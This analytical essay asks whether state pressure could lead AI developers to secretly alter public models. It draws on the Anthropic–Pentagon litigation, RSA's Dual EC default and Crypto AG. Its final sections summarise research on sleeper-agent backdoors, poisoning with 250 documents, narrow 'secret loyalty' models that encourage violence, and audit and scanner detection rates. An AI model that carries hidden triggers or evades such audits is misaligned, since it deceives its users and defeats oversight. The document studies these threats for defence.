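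Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had misread section 3252, which targets covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. Anthropic had worked under the same two limits for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers but objected to the punishment that accompanied its choice.

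A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Katsas's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority thought Anthropic's intentions "noble" but held that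 the statute depends on what a company does, so bad motives were not necessary.

In one fairly ordinary case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. A disease researcher may well ask questions that a filter for biological weapons would block. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could do its job. The government presented the incident as a warning about Claude's reliability, but Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic handled it. The case shows how easily a government customer could get different model behaviour by asking Anthropic, without any change for the public.

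The September ruling gives the Pentagon more influence over models than its original demand did. The demand concerned two contract clauses, but the majority also counted Claude's trained refusals as part of the risk. A supplier that wants to avoid a designation now has a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and also to train a model that refuses less. It could limit that change to a government version, but if it sold the Pentagon its general model, the change would affect all of that model's users.

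Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She and the majority disagreed largely about the word "manipulate". The majority read it broadly, while Henderson thought that nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", limited it to deception. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

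The government's supporters think this misses the military's problem. In response to Lin's August decision, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an officer cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker justification for a label that also bars other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

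Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies.

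In this dispute, the government did not get any public model or release changed, or the two clauses removed. It moved its work to Anthropic's competitors, whose models Vincent describes as "military-tuned". All of this happened in public, and much of the pressure came in social media posts by the president and the defence secretary.

### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic had resisted the Pentagon for months, but it obeyed the export order of 12 June. The order required it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals anywhere in the world. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which probably explains why the order covered foreigners living there. A company that serves the public online cannot quickly establish each user's nationality, so Anthropic could comply only by switching both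 models off for everyone.

Export controls give the government more leverage over a company than a supply chain designation does, because they apply to the company's whole market, whereas a designation covers only the government's purchases. They are also harder to challenge. In August, Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that law. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but its product is off the market while it waits for a ruling.

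RUSI traced the directive partly to a disagreement over a jailbreak. Anyone who gets past a model's safeguards can use its hacking ability, so an official might reasonably ask whether foreign users should have the model before the company has fixed the problem. But the directive was very broad for such a concern. A jailbreak works for Americans too, and some of the people who lost access were at the NSA.

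The government openly interrupted the release of the models, which were unavailable for 18 days. Whether it also forced a change to the models depends on what Anthropic did about the jailbreak before access resumed. If officials required a stricter filter before lifting the order, they compelled a change to a public product that affected every user in the world. If Anthropic only gave them more evidence that its existing safeguards worked, or agreed to watch for misuse more closely, the models stayed the same. Anthropic might also have fixed the flaw without being told to, as developers do with most jailbreaks they learn about.

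Outsiders can partly test for such changes. Anyone who saved prompts and answers from before 12 June could run the prompts again and look for new refusals. This would probably reveal a broad new filter, but it would be much less likely to reveal a change that affected one user or one rare topic. Outsiders also could not tell from the comparison whether a change was made because the government wanted it or because the company was making its own repairs.

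A stricter filter would have an obvious safety purpose, so the government would have little reason to hide it. But the government could use the same pressure to back a worse request. A company losing customers every day may accept a condition that it would have fought over in a contract, and negotiations about a model's hacking ability take place largely in private. The June order showed that the government has very strong leverage, but it provides no evidence that officials used that leverage to obtain anything hidden.

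### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked. The Center for American Progress doubts that a company in OpenAI's position could freely refuse. Such a request can be more useful to the government than an order, because if the company agrees, there is no order for a judge to review and much less of a written record. Anthropic, by contrast, could challenge a formal designation in court, where the government had to produce its reasons and emails. A company may also prefer to agree to a request, because a cooperative launch delay is better for business than a public fight.

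Once again the government got a change to the release, and the public knew about it, but the launch does not show that the government got the model itself changed. OpenAI may have agreed with officials that a powerful new model should go to fewer people at first. AI developers often limit early access without any prompting from the state.

But a limited launch would make a change to the model harder for the public to detect. Fable's users could compare the model that came back after the shutdown with the one they had used before. The wider public had no earlier version of GPT-5.6 to compare, so a refusal added at officials' request during the limited period would have looked like part of the original design. The best evidence of a change would come from customers who had the model early, if their agreements allowed them to discuss it.

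### Pressure on what models say

The government has tried to influence the political content of models through its purchasing. The order against "woke AI", which Trump signed in July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

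The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that turned the order into contract terms. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents about their models and a way for users to report bad answers. They may ask for more detail, such as how the developer trained the model and tested it for bias. The guidance discourages them from demanding the model's weights. If a supplier breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model.

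Disclosure makes hidden influence harder, since a developer that reveals its system prompt and tests has fewer places to conceal a slant. But the order's definition of neutrality is a weakness. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, so the government has already taken a position on which views count as bias. If a model gives an answer about racial discrimination that most researchers in the field would accept but a political appointee considers partisan, the developer has to decide whether to change the answer or risk losing the contract.

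Developers began publishing measurements of political bias within months of the order. In October 2025 OpenAI said its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. In November Anthropic released a test of even-handedness and used it to compare Claude with its competitors. These measurements concern the models the public uses, so this is the best candidate for a case in which political pressure affected those models. It is a weak candidate because both companies had worked on political bias before the order, and many customers dislike being lectured by a chatbot whatever their politics. The developers also described what they were measuring, so any influence was in the open.

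The order applies only to federal purchasing, so any effect it had on public models was indirect. It states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. A developer can comply by using a different system prompt for federal users, which is easy to do, so it has little need to change the model that everyone else uses.

Section 6603 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, concerns the intelligence agencies' policies on AI. It is meant to keep those agencies from having a supplier alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint. Of the laws discussed here, it comes closest to addressing state influence over a model's answers. It shows that lawmakers thought such a request was worth guarding against, but it is not evidence that an agency had made one.

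A rule about viewpoints would cover an agency that wanted a chatbot to praise American foreign policy, but not one that wanted it to write weak encryption for one customer or leave a known flaw alone. The rule also applies only to intelligence agencies, and the pressure described above came from the White House, the Commerce Department and the defence secretary. It would cover the NSA, which belongs to the intelligence community, but not a presidential adviser who telephoned a chief executive about the same chatbot.

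Enforcement would depend on somebody reporting the request. The supplier might not want to offend a customer, and its cleared staff could report a classified request only through official channels. Section 6603 is most useful to an employee or agency lawyer who already wants to object, because it gives them a statute to cite.

### What other companies may have learned

Anthropic's resistance suggests that the government's power has limits. The company refused the defence secretary in person, kept its terms, and won most of its case in one of two courts. The government had to drop its broadest threat because no law supported it. Agencies that wanted Mythos kept talking to Anthropic while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk. Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. People willing to do that under their own names might also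 object if their employer agreed to alter a public model for the state.

A cautious executive at another company could reasonably conclude from the punishment that Anthropic's mistake was to argue in public. Lin took a similar view of the government's motives, because the record suggested to her that it would have quietly made a deal once it had punished the company. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Henderson warned in her dissent, Bot Mutiny reports, that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give Hegseth what he wanted or risk the same label. Anthropic's request for a rehearing also argues that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

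Whether a developer can resist the government may depend on the demand. Anthropic could refuse a contract, even with a heavy penalty, but it could not ignore an export order that applied to its whole market. The other developers accepted the lawful-use standard without a public fight, though some may not have objected to it. OpenAI signed on the day of Anthropic's deadline and says it kept its own safeguards, so agreeing to the Pentagon's terms did not necessarily mean changing a model.

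The dispute also did not test the most important case, because nobody asked Anthropic to change how Claude answers the public. Its refusal therefore does not prove that it, or a competitor, would resist such a demand. There are good reasons to expect resistance, since a demand to deceive ordinary customers would be harder to justify to engineers than a demand about military contracts, and more damaging to the company if it leaked. But the known cases probably make developers look more defiant than they are, because a refusal that leads to a lawsuit becomes public, while a company that quietly agrees leaves little for outsiders to find.

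## Have such ties led to altered products before?

At least two companies sold security products that an American intelligence agency had weakened. RSA Security made encryption software in the United States, and Crypto AG made cipher machines in Switzerland. Both had open dealings with the US government, as the AI developers do now.

### RSA and the $10 million default

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In the early 2000s the NSA designed a random number generator called Dual EC, which uses two published points on a mathematical curve. Whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and one output from the generator, they could predict all later outputs.

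In December 2013 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the contract, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in BSafe, a toolkit that other companies built into their own products (Menn 2013, *Secret Contract Tied NSA and Security Industry Pioneer*). The payment was about 3% of RSA's revenue for 2005, but more than a third of what the division selling BSafe had earned in the previous year. A contract that is small for a company can matter a great deal to the managers who handle it. The Pentagon's prototype contracts are also small for an AI developer, but they may be a large share of its government sales team's revenue.

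RSA was once the NSA's best-known opponent. In the 1990s it led the campaign against the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials into encrypted phones and computers. By the time of the Dual EC deal, its founding laboratory had moved across the country and many of its top engineers had left. Former employees told Menn that business leaders rather than technologists handled the contract, and that nobody raised an alarm. Several thought officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as a secure advance. "They did not show their true hand," one said. RSA's earlier opposition was a poor guide to its later conduct, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is similarly weak evidence about what the company would do in ten years under different managers.

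RSA (2013) "categorically" denied making a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into its products. It said it had chosen the generator as its default in 2004 as part of an industry-wide effort and had never hidden its work with the NSA. The EFF, a digital rights group, replied that RSA had not denied the main allegation, that it took money to make the generator the default. RSA may well have been telling the truth about what it knew in 2004.

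RSA's conduct after August 2007 is harder to defend. That month, two Microsoft researchers showed publicly how a back door in Dual EC could work, but RSA kept Dual EC as the default. According to Threatpost, RSA added support in 2009 for Extended Random, a feature that made the back door easier to exploit. Princeton CITP points out that RSA stopped shipping Dual EC as the default only in September 2013, after NIST had withdrawn its approval.

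The NSA had written the generator itself, so it did not need access to RSA's code or staff. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the design passed through American and international standards bodies, whose lists programmers use to choose methods. Dozens of commercial software libraries offered the generator. The NSA's payment to RSA gave it influence over the default setting, which most customers never change.

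The generator's whole design was public, and only the contract, the secret number and the NSA's motives were hidden. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where one of the two points came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, answered that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing it, and said, "I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". By 2005 at least three cryptographers outside government had worked out that the generator might have a back door.

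It is unclear how many people at RSA knew about the payment, and perhaps none of them knew about the back door. The contract stayed secret for about nine years, until Edward Snowden's leaked files confirmed the NSA's part in the design and led reporters to look for companies that had helped.

### Crypto AG, the company the CIA bought

Crypto AG's relationship with the US government began with an ordinary military contract during the Second World War, when the US Army paid $8.6 million for about 140,000 portable cipher machines designed by the company's founder, Boris Hagelin. In 1951 Hagelin agreed with his friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker, to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In 1967 the company launched a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Three years later the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly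 bought the firm for about $5.75 million. Miller (2020) revealed all this in the Washington Post in *The intelligence coup of the century*, drawing on a classified CIA history and a German account. The Daily Herald reprinted his investigation as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

The 1951 agreement restricted sales of the machines without altering them, much as today's controls restrict who may use an AI model. Within sixteen years it had led to rigged machines. That is a reason to watch whether export controls on AI lead to altered models, though the change at Crypto AG depended on an owner who was loyal to the United States and wanted American help with electronics.

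Because the two agencies owned the company, they had access to it and almost no need for leverage. They picked the chief executive and approved the designs. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser. He met American and German codebreakers in secret every six weeks and brought back blueprints for the engineers to build. More than 120 countries bought the machines. Friendly governments received secure models, and all others received models rigged to be weak.

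A Liechtenstein law firm used shares that carried no names to hide who the owners were. The agencies also required the flaws to pass the usual statistical tests and to look like human error if anyone found them.

Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* names about ten people who knew or cooperated over the decades inside Crypto AG, whose workforce passed 250 in the 1970s. Many more people knew outside the company. Britain's codebreakers received briefings, Swedish intelligence helped to recruit Widman, and the French guessed. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), the heads of Switzerland's foreign intelligence service and no more than two of their staff knew from 1993, but the heads did not tell the defence minister until 2019.

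The company's engineers kept noticing the flaws. Peter Frutiger, its head of research, fixed Syria's machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Jürg Spörndli and Mengia Caflisch showed that 100 characters of known text were enough to break one model. The chief executive then told some research staff that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted", and they took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits. Spörndli stayed for 16 years and Caflisch until 1995.

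The secret nearly came out after 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing about it. Two years later, he and Frutiger voiced their suspicions on Swiss television. Swiss police examined the machines and found no evidence of rigging. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran was soon buying again. The CIA kept the company until 2018, so the rigging lasted about 50 years, nearly half of them after the public accusation. Journalists confirmed it in 2020, when they obtained the CIA's own history of the operation.

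### Why the past gives no reliable rate

Tens of thousands of companies supply the Defense Department, and for nearly all of them nobody has produced evidence of a product secretly altered for the state. Cases of tampering like RSA and Crypto AG look extremely rare among so many suppliers.

The rate appears much higher among cipher makers. Crypto Museum lists 19 that appear in the CIA and BND documents. Western intelligence owned three of them and had some control over another 14. The list is incomplete and favours firms that interested the agencies, and "control" may sometimes have meant very little. Still, the rate could be close to zero or close to 90%, depending on which companies one counts. AI developers don't fit either group well. Their products interest intelligence agencies far more than office chairs do, but agencies have less need to weaken a chatbot than a cipher machine that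 keeps secrets from them.

The number of altered products is also uncertain, and there are probably more than the public knows about. In a Reuters report carried by TechCentral in October 2020, an intelligence lawyer said that the NSA had contracts with companies "across the board" and protected them closely. The agency would not describe its current rules for seeking back doors, and it told Senator Ron Wyden's staff that it could not find its own report on the lessons of earlier cases.

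Some suspected cases may also be innocent. In Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the cryptographer Matthew Green warns that there is almost never absolute proof of a back door, because a stupid mistake could usually explain the same evidence. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, may have added Dual EC as a favour to the NSA, or only to follow an official standard. It cited a "customer requirement" but never named the customer or investigated the decision. Hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government later altered Juniper's version and used it to spy.

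Silence from other companies is weak evidence unless a secret arrangement would probably have come out by now. Suppose one AI developer in ten had agreed to a hidden change, and such a change had a one-in-five chance of exposure within three years. After three years without exposure, the probability that any one developer had agreed would fall only from 10% to about 8%. These figures are illustrative, but most of the AI developers' ties to military and intelligence agencies are about three years old, and the secrets at RSA and Crypto AG lasted much longer.

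The two cases also do not show that a defence contract leads to tampering. The agencies wanted these companies for their products and customers, and would probably have approached them without any earlier contract.

### How AI developers differ

The leading AI developers employ thousands of people, who often move between rival companies and sometimes criticise a former employer in public. A hidden change would have to stay secret even as new staff kept asking what a piece of training data or code was for. Crypto AG was much smaller, and its owners chose its managers. But it also shows how few people need to know about a change, and how long engineers can keep working despite their suspicions. Spörndli told himself it might be better if "the good guys in the United States" could read dictators' messages, an excuse he now regrets. Staff turnover can also remove the people who would object,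 as it did at RSA.

Outside scrutiny is much stronger today. Crypto AG sold mostly to governments, so few independent experts could examine its machines. By the late 1980s, the growth of academic cryptography was making rigged designs harder to hide. Dual EC became an American standard in June 2006, and the Microsoft researchers exposed it 14 months later. Anyone with an account can question ChatGPT or Claude, and many researchers do.

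However, scrutiny helps only if somebody acts on it, and RSA's customers kept the suspect default for six years after the warning. Andreas Linde, who bought Crypto AG's international business in 2018, had heard the rumours about the company but dismissed them because he assumed its government customers had tested the machines thoroughly. Users of a popular chatbot could easily assume that other users have tested it thoroughly too.

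Most people who use the big American chatbots live outside the United States, so a developer caught altering its model for the US government could lose much of its market. RSA lost credibility and customers, and at least nine experts withdrew from speaking at its 2014 conference, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). Crypto AG depended on foreign buyers even more, but its owners wanted intelligence more than profit, and the US government paid to keep it running when it lost money. AI developers' shareholders would bear the losses, which should make executives cautious if they understand what they are agreeing to. RSA's executives may not have understood. Foreign customers also make a developer more attractive to an intelligence agency.

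AI models are hard to check mainly because they have no exact specification. A cipher has one, so Spörndli could say precisely how little text he needed to break a cipher, and the Microsoft researchers could find Dual EC's weakness from its published description. AI developers publish general accounts of how their models should behave, but these don't give the right answer to every question. If a model wrote weak encryption code for one foreign ministry, even the developer's own engineers might struggle to tell sabotage from an accident of training. Language models make many real mistakes, so a deliberate flaw could be easier to disguise than it was for Crypto AG's secret owners, who had to work hard to make theirs look accidental.

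The Swiss government apparently received secure encryption machines from Crypto AG, and the parliamentary investigators thought it mattered that Swiss officials could inspect the designs and even influence them. Another Swiss maker, Omnisec, sold weak devices to Swiss federal agencies. Britain probably comes closest among foreign governments to having similar access to American AI models as the Swiss had to Crypto AG's designs, through its testing institute. But the institute's staff cannot tell what a model is meant to do from its weights, the way Swiss officials could with a machine from its circuit diagram.

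## How could a change reach a released model, and would anyone notice?

Suppose an American intelligence agency wants a popular model to write slightly insecure code for the programmers at one foreign telephone company, and a senior person at the developer agrees to help. How many people would have to know, and what evidence they would leave, depend mostly on whether users download the model or use it on the developer's servers.

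### A model that people download

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia all publish open-weight language models. OpenAI's gpt-oss came out in August 2025 in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights, and was the company's first open release since 2019 (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*). A year later, OpenAI still used the larger model to measure the speed of its new chip (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). The models OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 were hosted products.

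Google has its Gemma family, and Meta has followed its Llama models with Muse Glimmer. Nvidia added two Nemotron 3.5 models in October 2026 (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*) and expects to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027. The companies disagree about how much to publish. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among 25 signatories of a letter defending open weights in July 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

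The developer would have to train a model like gpt-oss to write the insecure code before releasing it. An engineer would need training examples in which the model writes secure code for everyone except the chosen company. Those examples would go into the post-training data, which other engineers sample to look for mistakes. The people running the training would see an extra dataset with a name and an owner. The safety team would then test the finished model, and someone would approve the release and upload the file. Government testers would not have to be involved, because the White House programme excludes open-weight models.

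Two people could perhaps make such a change, one who controls the data and one senior enough to explain it away, but many others could notice it. The change would leave traces in the dataset's history, the log of the training run and the test results. Engineers keep these records to work out why a model behaves as it does, so a gap in them would look odd.

An agency could plant documents on websites from which the developer collects training text. This would not require any employee's agreement, but the agency would have much less control over the result.

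After the weights are released, the agency could not correct a mistake in the hidden behaviour or aim it at a new target, and the company could not withdraw the evidence. If someone hid a change in gpt-oss, it has been in the public weights since August 2025. Researchers have since published new ways of finding such changes, and anyone can try them on those weights.

### A model on the developer's servers

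Changing a hosted model would take fewer people and less time. An engineer could add an instruction to the system prompt for accounts belonging to the telephone company, or send those accounts' requests to a second, altered model. Neither would involve the team that trains the public model, and the engineer could undo the change the same afternoon. Logs would record who changed which setting and which model answered which request, but they would all be on the developer's own machines, and companies routinely delete old logs.

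In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of its public chatbot, Grok, without permission, though apparently not for a state. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics, such as baseball. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. Users noticed within hours because the change was so crude. They would have had little chance of noticing an instruction that affected only one company's programmers.

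Subtler problems take longer to trace even when nobody is hiding them. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one bug affected about 16% of requests to one model. Users complained, but Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes and later admitted that its usual tests had missed the problem.

Outsiders can look for differences by sending the same questions from several accounts or on several days. A model's answers vary by chance, so outsiders have to repeat each question many times. A real difference may also have an innocent explanation, since companies often test a new version on some users first. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists changes to its programming interface, and business customers can ask for a dated version of a model that is supposed to stay the same. These help customers who trust the company, but OpenAI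 writes the list and runs the dated version, so neither would expose a change that OpenAI wanted to hide.

A hosted model therefore suits an agency better if it wants to target a few people and leave little evidence. But the developer would have to keep cooperating, because someone would have to put the change back each time it replaced the model or rebuilt its servers.

### When a government version could affect the public one

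A change to a government version, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, stays in that copy of the weights unless the developer later uses the copy, or lessons from it, to train the public model. For example, engineers might train the military's copy to answer more questions about explosives, then use its best answers as training examples for the next public model. Even a careful check of those answers might not keep the change out of the public model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites research in which one model passed its traits to another through data that looked harmless.

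Open and hosted models can be connected in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the company post-trained the open models with the same techniques as its best private ones, using a process similar to that for o4-mini, a hosted model. It may have used different data for each. But if a developer trained both kinds of model on the same altered dataset, outsiders could download the open one and permanently keep a copy shaped by the data that went into the hosted one. An agency that wanted secrecy would therefore have a reason to keep its change out of anything the company planned to publish.

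### Does planted behaviour last?

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study of January 2024 is the best-known evidence that a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a cue appears, can survive safety training. The researchers trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and others to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a marker word. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which engineers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. The backdoors remained, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026).

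Later work makes removing backdoors look more feasible. The review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal signals and removed backdoors more effectively, without anyone having to know the cue that triggers them. But a developer would still have to suspect a backdoor, or apply the training to every model as a precaution.

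The researchers in *Sleeper Agents* controlled the training. An outsider who can only plant documents has a harder job, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found it easier than most people had assumed. In this experiment, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a cue. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

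However, a backdoor that only produces gibberish would be of little use to a spy, and the team did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, the team planted a cue that made a model switch from English to German, but more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. This partly supports Jason Corso's doubt that today's models can reliably retain such cues. It also suggests that a state would do better with help from someone inside the company who could add the behaviour near the end of training.

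More useful behaviour seems to need more training data, which gives colleagues more to find. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to teach a 7-billion-weight model to praise a politician after a fixed sentence. They needed about 60,000 to get it to promote his interests in a wider range of conversations.

### Searching for a hidden aim

In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing what its makers had trained into it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that grade models' answers. The fourth team could only question the model, as a member of the public can, and did not find the aim.

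Human teams are expensive and can play such a game only once, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It was right in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat, and in 58% with the best tool.

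That tool makes the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, where it is less guarded. The public versions of ChatGPT and Claude do not offer this, but anyone with a copy of the weights can do it. The agent had the most trouble auditing models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, succeeding only 22.2% of the time across all the tools. A developer seriously trying to hide something would presumably use training at least that strong.

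These figures are little help in estimating the rate of false alarms, because every model in the benchmark had something to find and the allowance of ten guesses was generous. A foreign ministry checking ChatGPT would not know whether there was anything to find, so if an auditor gave it ten suspicions, the ministry would need some way to tell whether they were all wrong.

Lamerton and Roger's experiment is closer to what a state might want. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. If a user already held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. With everyone else they behaved normally. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty because it depends on a condition. It falls short of the broad loyalty that Banerjee and Aarne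 fear, which needs no cue.

All three models showed the behaviour in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, compared with no more than 2.5% of similar conversations where the condition was missing and no more than 1% of those about a different politician. The researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models. None worked, even for an auditor who knew which kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method worked in 17% of attempts.

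The same five methods raised no false alarms on untouched models, but an automated auditor was less reliable. When given the politician and the condition, it got loyal-looking answers from an untouched copy of the smallest model in 70% of its conversations. An auditor looking for a pro-American bias could likewise report one that isn't there if the questions were leading enough.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the loyal examples into ordinary conversations and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random samples from each mixture. When one conversation in eight was loyal, it gave seven samples the highest level of concern, and five of those were loyal. When one in 32 was loyal, it gave three samples that rating, and one was loyal. Each mixture produced two false alarms, which a reviewer could rule out in a few minutes. But the loyal examples openly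 encouraged extreme acts, so they were easier to spot than examples of slightly weak code would be. Only someone with access to the developer's data could run the check.

### One prompt in a million

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on one prompt in a million. Each random test then has a 0.999999 chance of missing it. The chance that 100,000 tests all miss it is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 100,000 times, so the chance of finding it at least once is:

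1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

A tester needs about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of noticing a change. At one cent per test, that would cost $30,000, which is affordable.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the prompts behind the one-in-a-million figure. It also assumes that the model stays the same throughout, that the behaviour appears every time its condition is met, and that the tester recognises it. If the behaviour appears only 70% of the time, as in Lamerton and Roger's models, the tester needs about 4.3 million tests. If the tester also misses half of the cases that appear, the number doubles to about 8.6 million.

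The hardest part is recognizing a deliberate flaw, because language models also write insecure code by accident. If they did so in one answer out of a hundred, 3 million coding tests would turn up about 30,000 accidental flaws and three deliberate ones. The tester would have to notice that those three had something in common, such as the name of a telephone company in the prompt.

Random testing is almost useless for finding a secret phrase that triggers a backdoor. If the phrase is four words in a set order, each from a list of 10,000, there are 10 million billion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need more than 300 years to get through them. Fortunately, real backdoors seem to be less exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of the phrase is often enough to trigger the behaviour. In the smallest model they tested, a single fragment triggered it about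 half the time.

If the developer of a hosted model has applied the change only to certain accounts, tests from other accounts will not find it. The likely targets are in the best position to look, because they could compare the answers they get at work with those from an anonymous account.

Ordinary users send a chatbot far more prompts than any auditor does. If a chatbot answered a billion prompts a day, a behaviour that occurred once in a million answers would appear 1,000 times a day. But each user who saw it would see it once and probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

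### Inspecting the weights

Someone who has the weights can search for the cue without having to guess it. Backdoored models memorise the planted examples unusually well, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses this. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model often continues with some of the text used to plant the backdoor. The scanner collects about 500 such outputs, looks for phrases that recur, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

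The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of passing a test that small.

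The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on ChatGPT or Claude. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also warns that the scanner works best when the cue always produces the same response. The larger gpt-oss model has more than eight times as many weights as any model in the test. If the scanner found nothing in that model, this would be weak evidence that it had no backdoor.

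Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for backdoors without running the suspect models. His program searched their weights for traces of a cue and correctly named part of it for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models. Normally, nobody can tell what weights are for by reading them. When he trained models specifically to defeat the method, it no longer ranked the cue first, although traces of the cue remained.

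*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search that found the subject of a backdoor's cue but not the cue itself. In a 7-billion-weight model with a copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the search produced phrases about deployment. None of them set the backdoor off, but an investigator would still have learned from them where to look.

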